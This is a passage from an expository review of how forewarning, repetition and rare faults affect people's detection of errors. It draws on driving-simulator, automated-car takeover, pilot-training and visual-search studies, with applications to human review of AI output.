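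Guo, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) ran such a check in *SusBench*, a study of manipulative web design. They altered real shopping websites as people used them, for example by adding a preselected extra purchase. The 29 participants knew only that they were in a "simulated online shopping experiment". Afterwards the researchers asked whether anything had seemed unusual, and then why there had been so many pop-ups and offers. Four participants (13.8%) suspected that these were part of the study, while the other 25 thought they came from the websites.

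With only 29 people, the true share could be from about 5% to 31%. Each participant also did 10 to 20 tasks, so this was not strictly a surprise trial. One of the four became suspicious because similar designs kept appearing on different websites, and thought this would not have happened on a single site. A study with one altered page per person might therefore arouse less suspicion.

Several of the 25 who suspected nothing said that pop-ups and offers were what they normally saw when shopping. The group therefore seems to have expected about as much manipulation as they would at home, which is what a study of field performance needs. But the check cannot show that they were as careful as they would be at home, since it is easier to be careless with a simulated purchase than with one's own money.

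How to treat suspicious participants is less obvious. Simons and Chabris discarded the answers of 14 observers who already knew about the effect or had heard of such experiments, which makes sense because their knowledge came before the video. But people can also become suspicious because they noticed the event. If 50 of 100 reviewers catch a planted error and 14 of those 50 then conclude that it was a test, excluding the 14 lowers the hit rate from 50% to 42% (36 of 86) by removing people who caught the error. Researchers should therefore ask when the suspicion began, exclude only people who were suspicious before the error appeared, and report the hit rate with and without them.

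### The ethics of withholding the purpose

The case for withholding the purpose is that unwarned people cannot be studied otherwise. If a hospital or a regulator relies on a hit rate that only forewarned reviewers can achieve, the people harmed by the missed errors never agreed to that risk either. Reviewers in a simulated task usually risk little more than embarrassment.

The main objection is that people can't fully consent to something they don't know about. Someone may be happy to review summaries for an hour but not to be tested on whether she overlooks mistakes, particularly if her employer could learn the result. Debriefing, in which researchers explain the true purpose afterwards, comes too late to give her that choice.

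Researchers can reduce the problem by withholding as little as possible. In Danilova and colleagues' experiment on password storage, people who knew they were in a study behaved much like those who thought they had a real job, so there is often no need to hide the study itself. Guo and colleagues told participants what data they would record and publish, and asked for consent to that. An ethics board had approved the study, and the researchers had checked that none of the designs used extreme shaming language. They explained the manipulation at the end. A consent form can also say that the researchers will explain part of the purpose only afterwards, which hints that something is hidden without revealing what to look for.

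Another objection is that people who learn that a study misled them may distrust the next one, leaving later researchers with forewarned participants. The gorilla experiment shows how quickly a surprise can stop working, although the main cause there was the experiment's fame. In 1999, Simons and Chabris had to exclude 14 of the 228 people they tested (6%) because those people knew about the effect. By 2010, 23 of Simons's 64 viewers (36%) knew the original experiment. Researchers who repeatedly test the same small group, such as the radiologists of one hospital, should expect word to spread much faster.

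Letting participants withdraw their data after the debriefing gives them some of the choice they lacked at the start. It can also distort the result, because those who missed the error have more reason to withdraw. If 50 of 100 people miss it and 10 of those 50 withdraw, the hit rate rises from 50% to 56%. Consent is important enough to justify this distortion, provided the researchers report how many people withdrew.

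## Expected and unexpected emergencies in simulators

Researchers can't put unsuspecting drivers in a real crash, so experiments on emergencies rely on simulators, closed test tracks and harmless signals such as a horn. An emergency can truly surprise each driver only once, but many of these experiments repeat it until drivers expect it. Since the 1960s, road-safety researchers have tried to estimate how surprised drivers would behave from the behaviour of alerted ones. These estimates are accurate for some measures but badly wrong for others.

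### What makes a simulator valid

A simulator has absolute validity if measurements such as braking time match those taken on the road. It has relative validity if conditions rank in the same order in both settings, so that whatever slows drivers on the road also slows them in the simulator. For relative validity, some researchers also require effects of a similar size. *Beyond Basics*, a paper on driving simulators, gives the example of testing people drunk and sober in both settings. Relative validity holds if alcohol changes driving in a similar way in both, though the numbers may differ.

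One machine can be valid for some measures and not for others. *Comparing treatment effects of oral THC on simulated and on-the-road driving performance* compared the two settings after drivers took a placebo or one of two doses of dronabinol, a form of the active ingredient in cannabis:

| Measure | Setting | Placebo | 10 mg | 20 mg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaving within the lane | Road | 19.6 cm | 21.0 cm | 22.1 cm |
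| Weaving within the lane | Simulator | 20.3 cm | 21.1 cm | 23.3 cm |
| Delay in responding to the car ahead | Road | 2.75 s | 3.70 s | 3.20 s |
| Delay in responding to the car ahead | Simulator | 2.29 s | 2.41 s | 2.73 s |

Weaving was nearly the same in the simulator and on the road, and it increased with the dose in both. Delays were about 0.5 to 1.3 seconds shorter in the simulator, so treating them as real-world values would overestimate how quickly drivers respond. The order of the delays by dose also differed, with drivers on the road slowest after the smaller dose. That difference could easily be chance, because the comparison included only about 11 drivers.

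*Correspondence between Simulator and On-Road Drive Performance* describes the evidence for absolute validity as limited, and *The Drives for Driving Simulation*, a review of earlier reviews, also found a lack of supporting data. But most of the reviews that addressed the question found that simulator results were associated with or predicted on-road test results.

Forewarning can damage absolute or relative validity. If expecting an emergency makes every driver react 0.3 seconds faster, the measured reaction times are wrong but comparisons between conditions remain valid. If it helps drivers more in one condition than in another, the experiment may rank the conditions wrongly. A more realistic simulator would not solve this, because the expectation comes from the study and would be just as strong in a real car.

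### A correction factor from five drivers

In *Drivers' brake reaction times*, Johansson and Rumar (1971) tried to calculate how quickly ordinary drivers brake when they are completely surprised. Their method, already set out in *Driver's brake-reaction times* (1965), combined results from a large group of alerted drivers with results from a very small group tested both alerted and surprised.

*Reaktionstid* (Herrstedt, 2007), a Danish literature review, describes the procedure. Police stopped 321 drivers on the open road, and the researchers told them to brake as soon as they heard a horn, which would sound within the next 10 kilometres. The researchers measured the time from the start of the horn until the brake lights came on.

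Five other drivers had a device in the car they used for commuting. It made a loud noise that stopped when they braked. In the surprise condition, the noise came without notice, after anything from a couple of hours to several days of driving. The researchers also tested these five while they were expecting the signal. On average, surprise made their times 1.35 times as long. Johansson and Rumar then applied this ratio to the large group:

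estimated surprised time = alerted time × (surprised time of the five / alerted time of the five)

The corrected median was 0.9 seconds, and a quarter of drivers had an estimated time above 1.2 seconds. Dividing these figures by 1.35 gives the alerted times, about 0.67 and 0.89 seconds.

The calculation assumes that the five drivers were typical, but five people are too few to establish that. If their individual ratios had a standard deviation of 0.3 (an invented figure), the 95% range for the average ratio would run from about 1.0, meaning no effect of surprise, to about 1.7. Herrstedt mentions a similar study from 1984 that found a ratio of 1.75. With that ratio, the corrected median would be 1.17 seconds instead of 0.9, and a car at 100 km/h travels over seven metres in the extra 0.27 seconds.

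Multiplying also assumes that surprise costs slow drivers more time than fast ones. Perhaps it adds the same delay for everyone. If that delay were 0.23 seconds, the median would be unchanged, but the estimates for slower drivers would be lower:

| Driver | Alerted time | Multiplied by 1.35 | With 0.23 s added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.67 s | 0.90 s | 0.90 s |
| Slower than three-quarters of drivers | 0.89 s | 1.20 s | 1.12 s |
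| Among the slowest | 2.00 s | 2.70 s | 2.23 s |

The choice matters most for the slowest drivers, the ones a road designer has to worry about. Herrstedt reports that a few alerted drivers took around 2 seconds, and quotes 2.7 seconds (2 multiplied by 1.35) from the American road-design guide as the time some drivers may need for a simple unexpected event.

The five drivers may also not have been very surprised. Johansson and Rumar discarded the first three measurements because people needed to get used to the device. After that, the drivers recognized the noise, knew how to respond and expected it to come again. The factor therefore corrects only for not knowing when a familiar signal will come, not for an event that a driver has never considered or one that requires a choice between braking and swerving. Johansson and Rumar warned that laboratory braking times do not transfer directly to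 real traffic.

Despite these weaknesses, the result is still cited. The American guide's calculation of how far ahead drivers must be able to see allows them 2.5 seconds to notice a hazard and start braking. According to Herrstedt, nobody knows why that value was chosen in 1954, and the Swedish experiment was later used to justify it. Trafitec's *Reaktionstid* (2023), a summary from the same Danish consultancy, also gives the experiment as the reason for the value. The value does leave a margin for error. In the road and track tests in *Driver Perception–Brake Response in Stopping Sight Distance Situations*, drivers took 1.1 seconds on average to respond to an unexpected object, and 95% responded within 2.0 seconds.

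A similar correction for error detection would test everyone with a warning, test a few people without one, and scale the results down. This would work only if the ratio between warned and unwarned detection rates were stable from one fault to another. In the 2022 code-review experiment by Braz and colleagues, instructed reviewers were about 15 times as likely as uninstructed ones to find the logging flaw, but only about three times as likely to find the weak algorithm. A factor taken from one flaw would not have worked for the other, even though both were in the same 160 lines of code.

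### How long surprised drivers take

Later researchers tried to estimate typical braking times for different kinds of event. In *A farewell to brake reaction times?*, Markkula, Engström and colleagues (2016) describe the best-known attempt, a review by Green (2000) that identified expectation as the main influence on braking time. Green estimated 0.70 to 0.75 seconds when drivers fully anticipate the event, 1.25 seconds for unexpected but common events such as the brake lights of the car ahead, and 1.5 seconds, roughly twice the fully anticipated time, for surprises such as something suddenly moving into the car's path.

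Summala (2000) objected that the estimates did not account for urgency. A driver who sees brake lights far ahead has no reason to brake hard, and may respond slowly because waiting is sensible. When a collision is about four seconds away, unwarned drivers start braking after 1.0 to 1.3 seconds on average, and in very urgent situations they can do so within a second. Part of the delay attributed to surprise may therefore come from comparing alerted drivers who were told to brake immediately with surprised drivers who had time to spare.

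Markkula and colleagues took this argument further with recordings of 116 real crashes and 241 near-crashes in which one vehicle ran up behind another. They measured how quickly the vehicle ahead was growing in the driver's view. If θ is the angle that the vehicle takes up and θ̇ is the rate at which this angle grows, then at ordinary distances:

θ̇ / θ ≈ closing speed / distance = 1 / time to collision

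A driver 50 metres behind another car and approaching it at 5 metres per second sees it grow by 10% per second. At 20 metres and 10 metres per second, the rate is 50% per second. Drivers typically began braking less than a second after this rate reached a threshold, and even sooner when the situation was more urgent.

Markkula and colleagues conclude that timing drivers from a researcher-defined "hazard onset" is misleading. Suppose the brake lights of the car ahead come on, the car starts to loom noticeably 1.4 seconds later, and the driver behind brakes 2.1 seconds after the lights came on. That is a very slow reaction to the brake lights, but it is only 0.7 seconds after the looming began, about as long as an alerted driver needs. An alerted driver could brake much earlier just by responding to the brake lights. On this account, a warning changes what drivers respond to and need not make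 them respond any faster. Similarly, the insurance reviewer starts comparing quotations with the original letters after a warning.

The recordings are also biased, because they leave out drivers who braked gently in good time and so had neither a crash nor a near-crash. The times therefore describe only drivers whose situation became critical.

### What repetition does to a comparison

Many experiments are designed mainly to test whether a device or distraction changes how fast drivers brake, so their absolute values can be wrong as long as the comparison is sound. Two experiments by overlapping teams at Chalmers University of Technology and Volvo in Sweden tested whether such comparisons are sound. They examined different comparisons and reached opposite answers.

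Ljung Aust, Engström and Viström (2013), in *Effects of forward collision warning and repeated event exposure on emergency braking*, studied a device that alerts drivers when they are about to hit the vehicle ahead. The vehicle ahead braked hard in a moving simulator. The researchers found no effect of the device in the first emergency, but a strong effect when they repeated it.

Their explanation is that surprised drivers responded to the traffic itself, whether or not the device sounded. When the event was repeated, drivers with the device had learned what the sound meant and braked when they heard it, without waiting to see how the situation developed. In support of this explanation, following distance strongly affected response times when drivers were responding to the traffic, but not once they were responding to the alert.

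Averaging over repeated emergencies would hide all this. Suppose an alert saves no time at the first emergency and half a second at each of the next five. The average saving is 0.42 seconds, which looks like a worthwhile safety benefit, but a driver who meets one such emergency in ten years would get none of it. Repetition would have removed even the experiment's relative validity, because surprised drivers are equally fast with and without the alert.

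However, the first exposure may be too harsh a test. Owners of a car with a collision alert sometimes hear it in minor incidents, and may learn to brake at the sound before they need to. If most alerts are false, they may instead learn to ignore it. Drivers' responses to the first or sixth emergency in a simulator therefore don't quite match those of someone who has owned the car for a year. The fairest test would be to give people the device for some months and then surprise them with an emergency.

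One result on mental load is more reassuring. *Effects of working memory load and repeated scenario exposure on emergency braking* (Engström, Ljung Aust and Viström, 2010) tested how drivers responded to a suddenly braking vehicle, in some cases while doing a task that occupied their working memory, much as a hands-free phone call does. Repetition made drivers lift their foot from the accelerator much sooner. The memory task delayed this by 178 milliseconds, and the study found no sign that the delay depended on whether the event was new or familiar. Moving the foot to the brake took the same time in every condition.

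A researcher could therefore use repeated emergencies to measure how much mental load slows people, although the braking times themselves would be too short. The lack of a detectable interaction doesn't prove that the delay is the same in both cases, but the results didn't resemble the all-or-nothing pattern of the collision alert. This is probably because people have to learn how to use an alert, while a distraction can slow them the first time.

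The way drivers steered also seemed to change little with repetition in an experiment with 24 truck drivers at the Swedish National Road and Transport Research Institute. After about four minutes of ordinary simulated driving, a car overtook the truck, pulled in and braked so hard that the driver had to swerve. The researchers then explained the event and repeated it six times, mixed with eight versions that required no swerve. In the repeated events, drivers began to steer about half a second earlier, but they turned the wheel about as far and as fast as when surprised, and each driver's personal style stayed almost exactly the same.

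This conclusion rests on eight drivers who avoided the car both times. Many of the others had dropped out of the comparison because of what they did when surprised:

| | Unexpected event | Repeated events |
|---|---|---|
| Driver tried to steer away | 16 of 24 (67%) | 141 of 143 (99%) |
| Driver steered and avoided a collision | 9 of 24 (38%) | 88 of 143 (62%) |

Drivers did better in the repeated events even though the researchers had made the car brake harder to offset their shorter reaction times. Repetition had little effect on how people steered but a large effect on whether they steered at all. The repeated data are therefore useful for modelling an evasive manoeuvre, but they would badly inflate an estimate of how often drivers will avoid the car, which is the measure closest to a hit rate.

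*Prepared for the expected but unready for the unexpected* (Massironi, Petilli and colleagues, 2025) found that drivers in a virtual task braked more slowly when their expectations about distractions were not met, although they kept to their lane more precisely. A warning can speed up reactions, but it can apparently also slow them if it is about the wrong thing.

### Taking over from an automated car

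Driving an automated car is closer to overseeing an AI system than ordinary driving is, because the person watches while the car does most of the driving. In a takeover, the person resumes control, with or without a request from the car. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* found that people supervising an automated car in a simulator began their first relevant manoeuvre later than people driving manually.

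Repetition has a large effect here too. Across 129 experiments, the average takeover took 2.72 seconds. In experiments that compared people's first and second takeovers, the second was on average a second faster. Practice with the controls must account for some of that. In a handful of experiments that varied only whether people could anticipate the request, for example because it came at regular intervals, anticipation shortened takeovers by about half a second. Hopkins (2019), in *Human Automation Coordination*, likewise found that drivers in a simulator put their hands on the wheel sooner when there were outward signs that the automation might fail.

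Other results go against this pattern. Lotz, Russwinkel and Wohlfarth (2020), in *Take-over expectation and criticality in Level 3 automated driving*, had professional truck drivers ride in an automated truck on a test track and analysed the data from 20 of them. A yellow warning came at the end of each straight, before a steep curve that the automation could not handle, so drivers could expect it. A red warning could come anywhere. Drivers took slightly longer on average to steer or use a pedal after the yellow warning (1.22 seconds) than after the red one (1.11 seconds), but the effect of expectation was not statistically significant.

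But the two warnings also differed in urgency. The yellow one started a ten-second countdown, while drivers were told to take over as soon as possible after the red one. The yellow warning's lower urgency may have cancelled the advantage of expecting it. Drivers did show other signs of expecting it. Their eyes were already on the road when the warning came in about half of the yellow takeovers, compared with one of 53 red ones. They also reached for the wheel slightly sooner after the yellow warning (0.71 seconds against 0.77), a statistically significant difference.

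On the last straight, the researchers replaced the yellow warning with a red one and again found no reliable difference in response time. But drivers still expected a warning at that spot, and only its colour was new. None of them was unwarned at any point in the experiment, because the researchers had told them all that warnings could come at any moment and had taken them through seven practice takeovers. The experiment shows that knowing exactly when a request will come makes little difference to professionals already prepared for one, but it did not test drivers who have stopped expecting requests altogether.

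Lotz and colleagues also cite an experiment in which surprising, critical takeovers were 200 milliseconds faster than expected ones, which fits Summala's point about urgency. On public roads, *Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving* found no significant change in how much drivers watched the road across four takeover requests in one day. Some looked away most of the time and others hardly at all, whatever they had experienced before.

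All these drivers received a request that told them when to act. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, studied drivers who received no such request. On a test track, 76 people supervised a car that drove itself almost perfectly for 30 minutes behind another vehicle. That vehicle then changed lanes, revealing a stationary balloon car or a garbage bag in the road. The automated car did not brake, steer or sound an alert. Twenty-one people (28%) hit the object while looking at it.

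These people had a good deal of forewarning. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) reports that 60 of them had classroom training and the other 16 had written instructions. The researchers told everyone to supervise continuously and intervene when necessary, and gave objects in the lane as an example of what the system could not handle. Anyone who looked away for too long got a reminder. Some also had to keep their hands on the wheel, which made no difference to how they responded.

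Of those who crashed, 95% said afterwards that they had expected the car to deal with the object. They had heard that it couldn't, but after half an hour of faultless driving they apparently came to believe it could. Only people who reported high trust in the system crashed, but they rated their trust after the event, which may have influenced the rating.

Forewarning may still have reduced crashes. Every driver received the instructions, so the crash rate without them is unknown and might have been much higher. Being in an experiment may also have made drivers less careful. They were on a closed track with researchers in the back seat, and may have assumed that nobody would let them come to harm. In that case, the 28% would overstate how many drivers would crash on a public road, which is the opposite of the error that forewarning usually causes.

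*It's about time!* (Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza, 2022) repeated the stationary-car version with automation that people did not have to supervise. The car issued a takeover request either 9 or 18 seconds before it would reach the object. All 33 drivers who got a request avoided the object, and those with the earlier request began braking sooner, even before the object came into full view. The participants were Volvo employees and had to switch the automation off before the emergency, so the experiment differed from the earlier one in more than the request. Another 15 people, whose cruise control managed only the car's speed, got no request and also avoided the object, perhaps because they had been steering all along and never came to rely on the car to do it.

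Together, the two experiments suggest that general instructions have little effect when a system seems to work, while a request at the right moment is very effective. But such a request, like the dialog box in *Are You Sure?*, can help only with problems the system has already detected.

### Pilots who know which emergency is coming

Airline pilots train for emergencies far more than drivers do, but regulations require standardised tests, so pilots can often predict what they will be tested on. The news report *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015) describes how Casner, Geven and Williams used a flight simulator to examine whether this training works. They were responding to several fatal crashes in which pilots had failed to apply skills they had learned. Their 2013 paper compared how pilots responded to emergencies presented as in training and to the same kinds of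 emergency when they did not expect them. Surprised pilots had substantial difficulty applying procedures they had learned.

The pilots' skills were real, but in the familiar tests they didn't have to recognise what was wrong. A pilot who knows that the next exercise is an engine failure only has to carry out the procedure. In flight, she first has to work out that an engine has failed and drop any other explanation she had for the odd readings. Some researchers call skills that depend on advance cues "brittle".

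Less predictable training seems to help. In a later simulator experiment, pilots who had practised with varied and unpredictable scenarios coped better with an unexpected situation than pilots with conventional training. The groups did not differ reliably in the control tests, so an airline that relied on those tests alone would have had no reason to prefer the unpredictable training.

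## Inspection tasks with common and rare faults

Drivers who face repeated emergencies in a simulator learn to expect the next one. Inspectors who often encounter faults also learn to expect them, even if nobody mentions faults. A reviewer's chance of receiving at least one faulty item in the first ten is 99.9% when half the items are faulty, but under 10% when 1% are.

The more firmly she held her earlier belief, the more slowly she adjusts. Suppose she arrives expecting 1% of items to be faulty, and gives this belief as much weight as if she had seen one fault in 100 items. After 20 items, ten of them faulty, her estimate is (1 + 10) / (100 + 20), or about 9%. After 100 items with 50 faults, it is 51/200, or about 26%. If she notices only half of those 50 faults and nobody corrects her, her estimate is just 13%.

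People also apply such an expectation to other items. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment on a platform where people compete for prizes by labelling medical images. The 290 participants judged whether white blood cells were cancerous. Two-thirds of the images came without feedback, and 20% of these showed cancerous cells. The rest came with the right answer, and 20% of them showed cancerous cells for some participants and 50% for others. Participants who saw the higher share missed fewer cancerous cells in the images without feedback, but raised more false alarms. In an oversight study, a practice batch full of errors could therefore inflate the hit rate in a main batch with a realistic error rate.

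### The low-prevalence effect

The best-known demonstration is *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005). Participants looked for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent objects, a task similar to screening luggage. They missed about 7% of the tools when 50% of the displays contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did.

People who see few targets also get less practice at recognising them, which could explain the extra misses. Wolfe and colleagues checked this by comparing prevalences of 1% and 34% after participants had seen similar numbers of targets, and participants still missed more at 1%. Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), in *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, made a similar check with dashcam videos. Sixteen drivers watched clips lasting a third of a second and reported whether each contained a hazard, such as a pedestrian in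 the road. They missed 40% of hazards when 4% of clips contained one. When half the clips contained one, they missed 19% in the first 40 clips, which included about as many hazards as the whole low-prevalence session.

### Slips, early stopping and a stricter criterion

Some misses are slips, in which a person sees the target but gives the wrong answer out of habit. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, had 20 young adults look for a tool among as many as 18 blurred photographs. Half of them could press a key to reverse their previous answer. The miss rates were:

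| Displays with a tool | No correction possible | Correction group, first answers | Correction group, final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

Fleck and Mitroff concluded that people do not miss rare targets more often when they can correct themselves. They suggested that researchers might therefore safely include more targets than occur in reality. If they were right, their finding would support using many errors in oversight studies.

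But final misses rose from 4% to 10%, and with only ten people in the group, a real increase of that size could easily fail to reach statistical significance. Misses in the correction group rose by 19 points before corrections and 6 points after them, so slips explain about two-thirds of the rise. Later experiments found the effect even when people could correct their answers. In one by Kosovicheva and colleagues, drivers who could do so missed 34% of rare hazards and 18% of common ones.

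Participants in Fleck and Mitroff's experiment answered in under three seconds on average, so slips are probably much less common among people who spend minutes reading a document. Slips could matter for someone who clicks "approve" on an AI agent's actions hundreds of times a day. An undo button would help that person. Fleck and Mitroff similarly suggest letting baggage screeners rewind the conveyor belt.

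Other misses come from stopping too early. Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017), in *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms*, report that Rich and colleagues (2008) used eye tracking and found that most misses of rare targets occurred because people gave up before looking at the target. Peltier and Becker (2016) attributed 76% of misses at 10% prevalence to this. Forcing people to wait before answering did not remove the effect, perhaps because they can wait without searching.

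Stopping early can be sensible. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a worker who checks an AI system's drafts. If a fault takes κ minutes to find on average, the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ). Let q be the share of faulty drafts, R the minutes needed to repair a fault, and c the minutes that a missed fault eventually costs someone. The worker who minimises the total time lost checks nothing if q is below q† = κ/(c − R). Above that threshold:

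best checking time = κ × ln(q/q†)

hit rate = 1 − q†/q

In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, R is 10 and c is 600, so q† is about 0.85%. The formulas then give:

| Faulty drafts | Best checking time | Hit rate | Faults missed per 1,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 minutes | 98% | 8.5 |
| 5% | 9 minutes | 83% | 8.5 |
| 1% | 50 seconds | 15% | 8.5 |

The same conscientious worker would therefore catch 98% of faults in a study where half the drafts are faulty and 15% in an office where 1% are. The number of missed faults per 1,000 drafts stays constant because the worker spends more time checking when faults are more common. Real workers know neither q nor c, so the table shows a possible size for the effect but can't predict its size in any particular workplace.

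In the remaining misses, people look at the target but decide it is harmless because their criterion has become stricter. The road clips isolate this cause fairly well, because every clip lasted a third of a second and viewers could not shorten it. As hazards became rare, misses rose from 18% to 40% and false alarms fell from 8.6% to 1.4%, while sensitivity did not change reliably. The optimal-criterion formula predicts this pattern when people come to expect fewer targets.

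Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, propose a different explanation. They had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls and often asked whether they had been thinking about something else. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the prevalence effect. But participants answered "absent" faster when targets were rare, as people usually do, and more slowly when their minds wandered, so mind wandering can't fully explain the effect. The experiment also did not control when people's minds wandered, so it is weaker evidence about cause than one that did.

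### How people learn that targets are rare

In the road-hazard experiments, the effect depended heavily on feedback:

| Feedback to viewers | Missed, hazards in 50% of clips | Missed, hazards in 4% of clips |
|---|---|---|
| After every clip | 18% | 40% |
| Only after a missed hazard | 16% | 26% |
| None after individual clips | 24% | 27% |

Feedback isn't always necessary, though. Fleck and Mitroff found a large effect without it, but they told participants before each set of displays whether tools would be common or rare. Participants could also keep count themselves, because a tool is easy to recognise once seen. It is harder to be sure whether a brief road scene was hazardous, so viewers may need feedback to learn how rare hazards are.

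Across the 62 comparisons that Caruso and colleagues analysed, rarity shifted the criterion by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, which is very large. Less precise studies tended to report bigger shifts, possibly because small studies with weak results went unpublished, and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked the data needed for the analysis. The researchers also warn that laboratory studies with constant feedback may exaggerate the effect compared with workplaces where people seldom learn whether they were right. The true average is probably smaller, but the evidence that a shift exists is strong.

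For overseers of AI, the effect may therefore depend on the kind of error. Someone checking citations can see that almost all of them are real, and may soon stop expecting a false one. It is harder to confirm whether an AI system's advice is sound, so the rarity of bad advice may have less effect on the person judging it.

### Exceedingly rare targets

In most laboratory studies, targets appear in a few per cent of displays, because at one per thousand a participant would need days to see enough of them. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (Mitroff and Biggs, 2014) avoided this problem by using data from *Airport Scanner*, a phone game in which players look for banned items in simulated X-rays of luggage. According to APS's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, the data covered about 200 million trials. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27%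 of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

The relation between frequency and detection was logarithmic, so each tenfold fall in frequency lowered the detection rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. Frequency predicted detection closely across items (adjusted R² = 0.92). But the rare and common items were different objects, so the gap may be partly because the rare ones were harder to recognise or because players had barely learned what they looked like.

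In the game, the frequency of each item affected how often players missed it, even though banned items as a whole were much more common. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* also found that people looking for two targets at once missed the rarer one more often. An oversight study could therefore match the overall error rate at work and still give misleading results. If most of the study's errors are wrong dates, reviewers will learn to look for wrong dates, and their overall hit rate will be a poor guide to how often they catch an invented quotation.

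### Mammograms and the disagreement over radiologists

In British breast screening, fewer than 1% of mammograms show a cancer. Kunar and colleagues trained people to find cancers in mammograms, and the participants missed a larger share of the cancers when cancers were rare. In further experiments, participants saw prompts like those from computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious areas. Correct prompts reduced misses, but participants missed a large share of the cancers that the prompts did not mark.

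When participants had to look for a range of masses, wrong prompts increased both misses and false alarms. With prompts, the prevalence effect was no longer detectable. Perhaps participants relied more on the prompts than on their own sense of how common the masses were. If so, the prompts' error rate may be the rate that matters most to someone overseeing such a system.

Experiments with medical professionals have had mixed results. Kunar and colleagues describe a laboratory study by Gur and colleagues (2003), *The prevalence effect in a laboratory environment*, in which changing how often images showed abnormalities such as lung nodules and rib fractures hardly affected performance. Reed and colleagues (2011) found that people reading chest X-rays looked longer and at more places when lesions were more common. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and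 Wolfe (2013) inserted known cancers into real breast screening, and readers missed more of them than when cancers were common.

Much of the disagreement may come from how the studies measured performance. Gur and colleagues used the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a reader finds a randomly chosen abnormal image more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one. In the equal-variance model:

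area = Φ(d′/√2)

This formula does not include the criterion, so a reader with a d′ of 2 has an area of 0.92 whether her criterion gives a hit rate of 84% or 32%. Readers could therefore miss far more abnormalities when abnormalities are rare, and the area would not change. Gur and colleagues' result is good evidence that rarity did not make readers worse at telling images apart, but it cannot rule out a stricter criterion.

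Fleck and Mitroff offer a different explanation. Radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, so they should make few of the slips that inflate misses in rapid laboratory tasks. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain the extra misses in real screening. Expertise is an unlikely explanation, because Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices in how far rarity shifted their criterion.

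### What reduces the effect

Warning people that they often miss rare events does not seem to be enough to prevent it. In one experiment, Kosovicheva and colleagues gave half of the participants this warning and urged them to look for the rare hazards. Across both halves, participants missed 57% of hazards at 1% prevalence and 37% at 10%, and the warning made no significant difference. With 16 people in each half, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. But all participants were already looking for hazards, so the warning gave them nothing new to look for.

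Inspectors may also find more faults when they know they are being watched. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, cite an experiment in which filming participants improved detection overall but did not shrink the gap between rare and common targets. If this holds for oversight, an observed trial could overstate field performance even when errors occur in it at a realistic rate.

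A more successful remedy is to give people occasional bursts of frequent targets. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies in a 2007 paper. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, this was the only one that helped people find more of the rare targets. During the bursts, half the displays contained a target and participants learned whether they had been right. The bursts also increased false alarms.

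Becker and colleagues compared such a burst with scattering extra targets throughout the task. Their 102 students searched for a T among Ls in 250 displays, 25 of which contained one. Both a burst of 50 extra displays and 50 scattered displays with a T raised the hit rate for the original targets, and false alarms stayed below about 2%. The scattered displays raised target prevalence from 10% to 25% (75 of 300 displays). A later experiment suggested that this higher prevalence contributed more to the benefit than the feedback did. The remedy thus works for the same reason that studies with many errors inflate hit rates.

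It also has the same limitation as a warning about one kind of fault. When participants searched for both Ts and Os, the benefit was mainly for the letter that appeared more often in the extra displays. Eye tracking suggested that participants had learned to look towards shapes resembling that letter, but they did not inspect more of the display.

Changing the question can also help. In *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy*, participants were asked to pick the item most similar to the target in every display, whether or not the target was there. In three experiments with about 40 people each, this left no detectable prevalence effect. However, people using this method pick something from every display, including the vast majority with no target. Becker and colleagues report that when Gillies and Kosovicheva added a second step, in which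 participants decided whether the chosen item really was a target, the effect returned at that step.

An insurer could still use the idea by asking reviewers to mark the most doubtful sentence in each summary and having someone else check it against the doctor's letter. The person making the yes-or-no decision would then have the evidence. However, someone would have to check a sentence in every summary, which is only worthwhile if each check is quick.

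Adding more reviewers can backfire if the majority decides. In an earlier experiment that Epping and colleagues reanalysed, students who knew that only 10% of cells were cancerous missed 51% of them on average. Majority votes of seven students missed even more. If each of three independent reviewers misses a fault with probability m, the majority misses it with probability:

m³ + 3m²(1 − m)

For m = 60% this is 65%, and with seven reviewers it is 71%. Acting on a single objection would reduce misses but increase false alarms.

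Asking for probabilities gave better results in the field experiment. Among people whose feedback images were 20% cancerous, group labels based on nine yes-or-no answers missed 28% of cancerous cells. Epping and colleagues instead averaged nine probability judgements and corrected them using images with known answers:

log-odds of corrected probability = α × log-odds of stated probability + β

Correcting both the individual and the group judgements reduced misses to about 9%, with about 3% false alarms. The group correction was essential, because without it more than half of the cancerous cells stayed below the 50% cut-off. The method needs items with known answers, which an organisation could obtain for AI output by checking a random sample thoroughly.

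### Prevalence when the reviewer checks AI output

Few experiments so far have varied only how often an AI system is wrong and counted how many of its errors people catch. Epping and colleagues' field experiment is close in form, since many people now label data for AI systems, but its participants judged cells rather than an AI system's answers.

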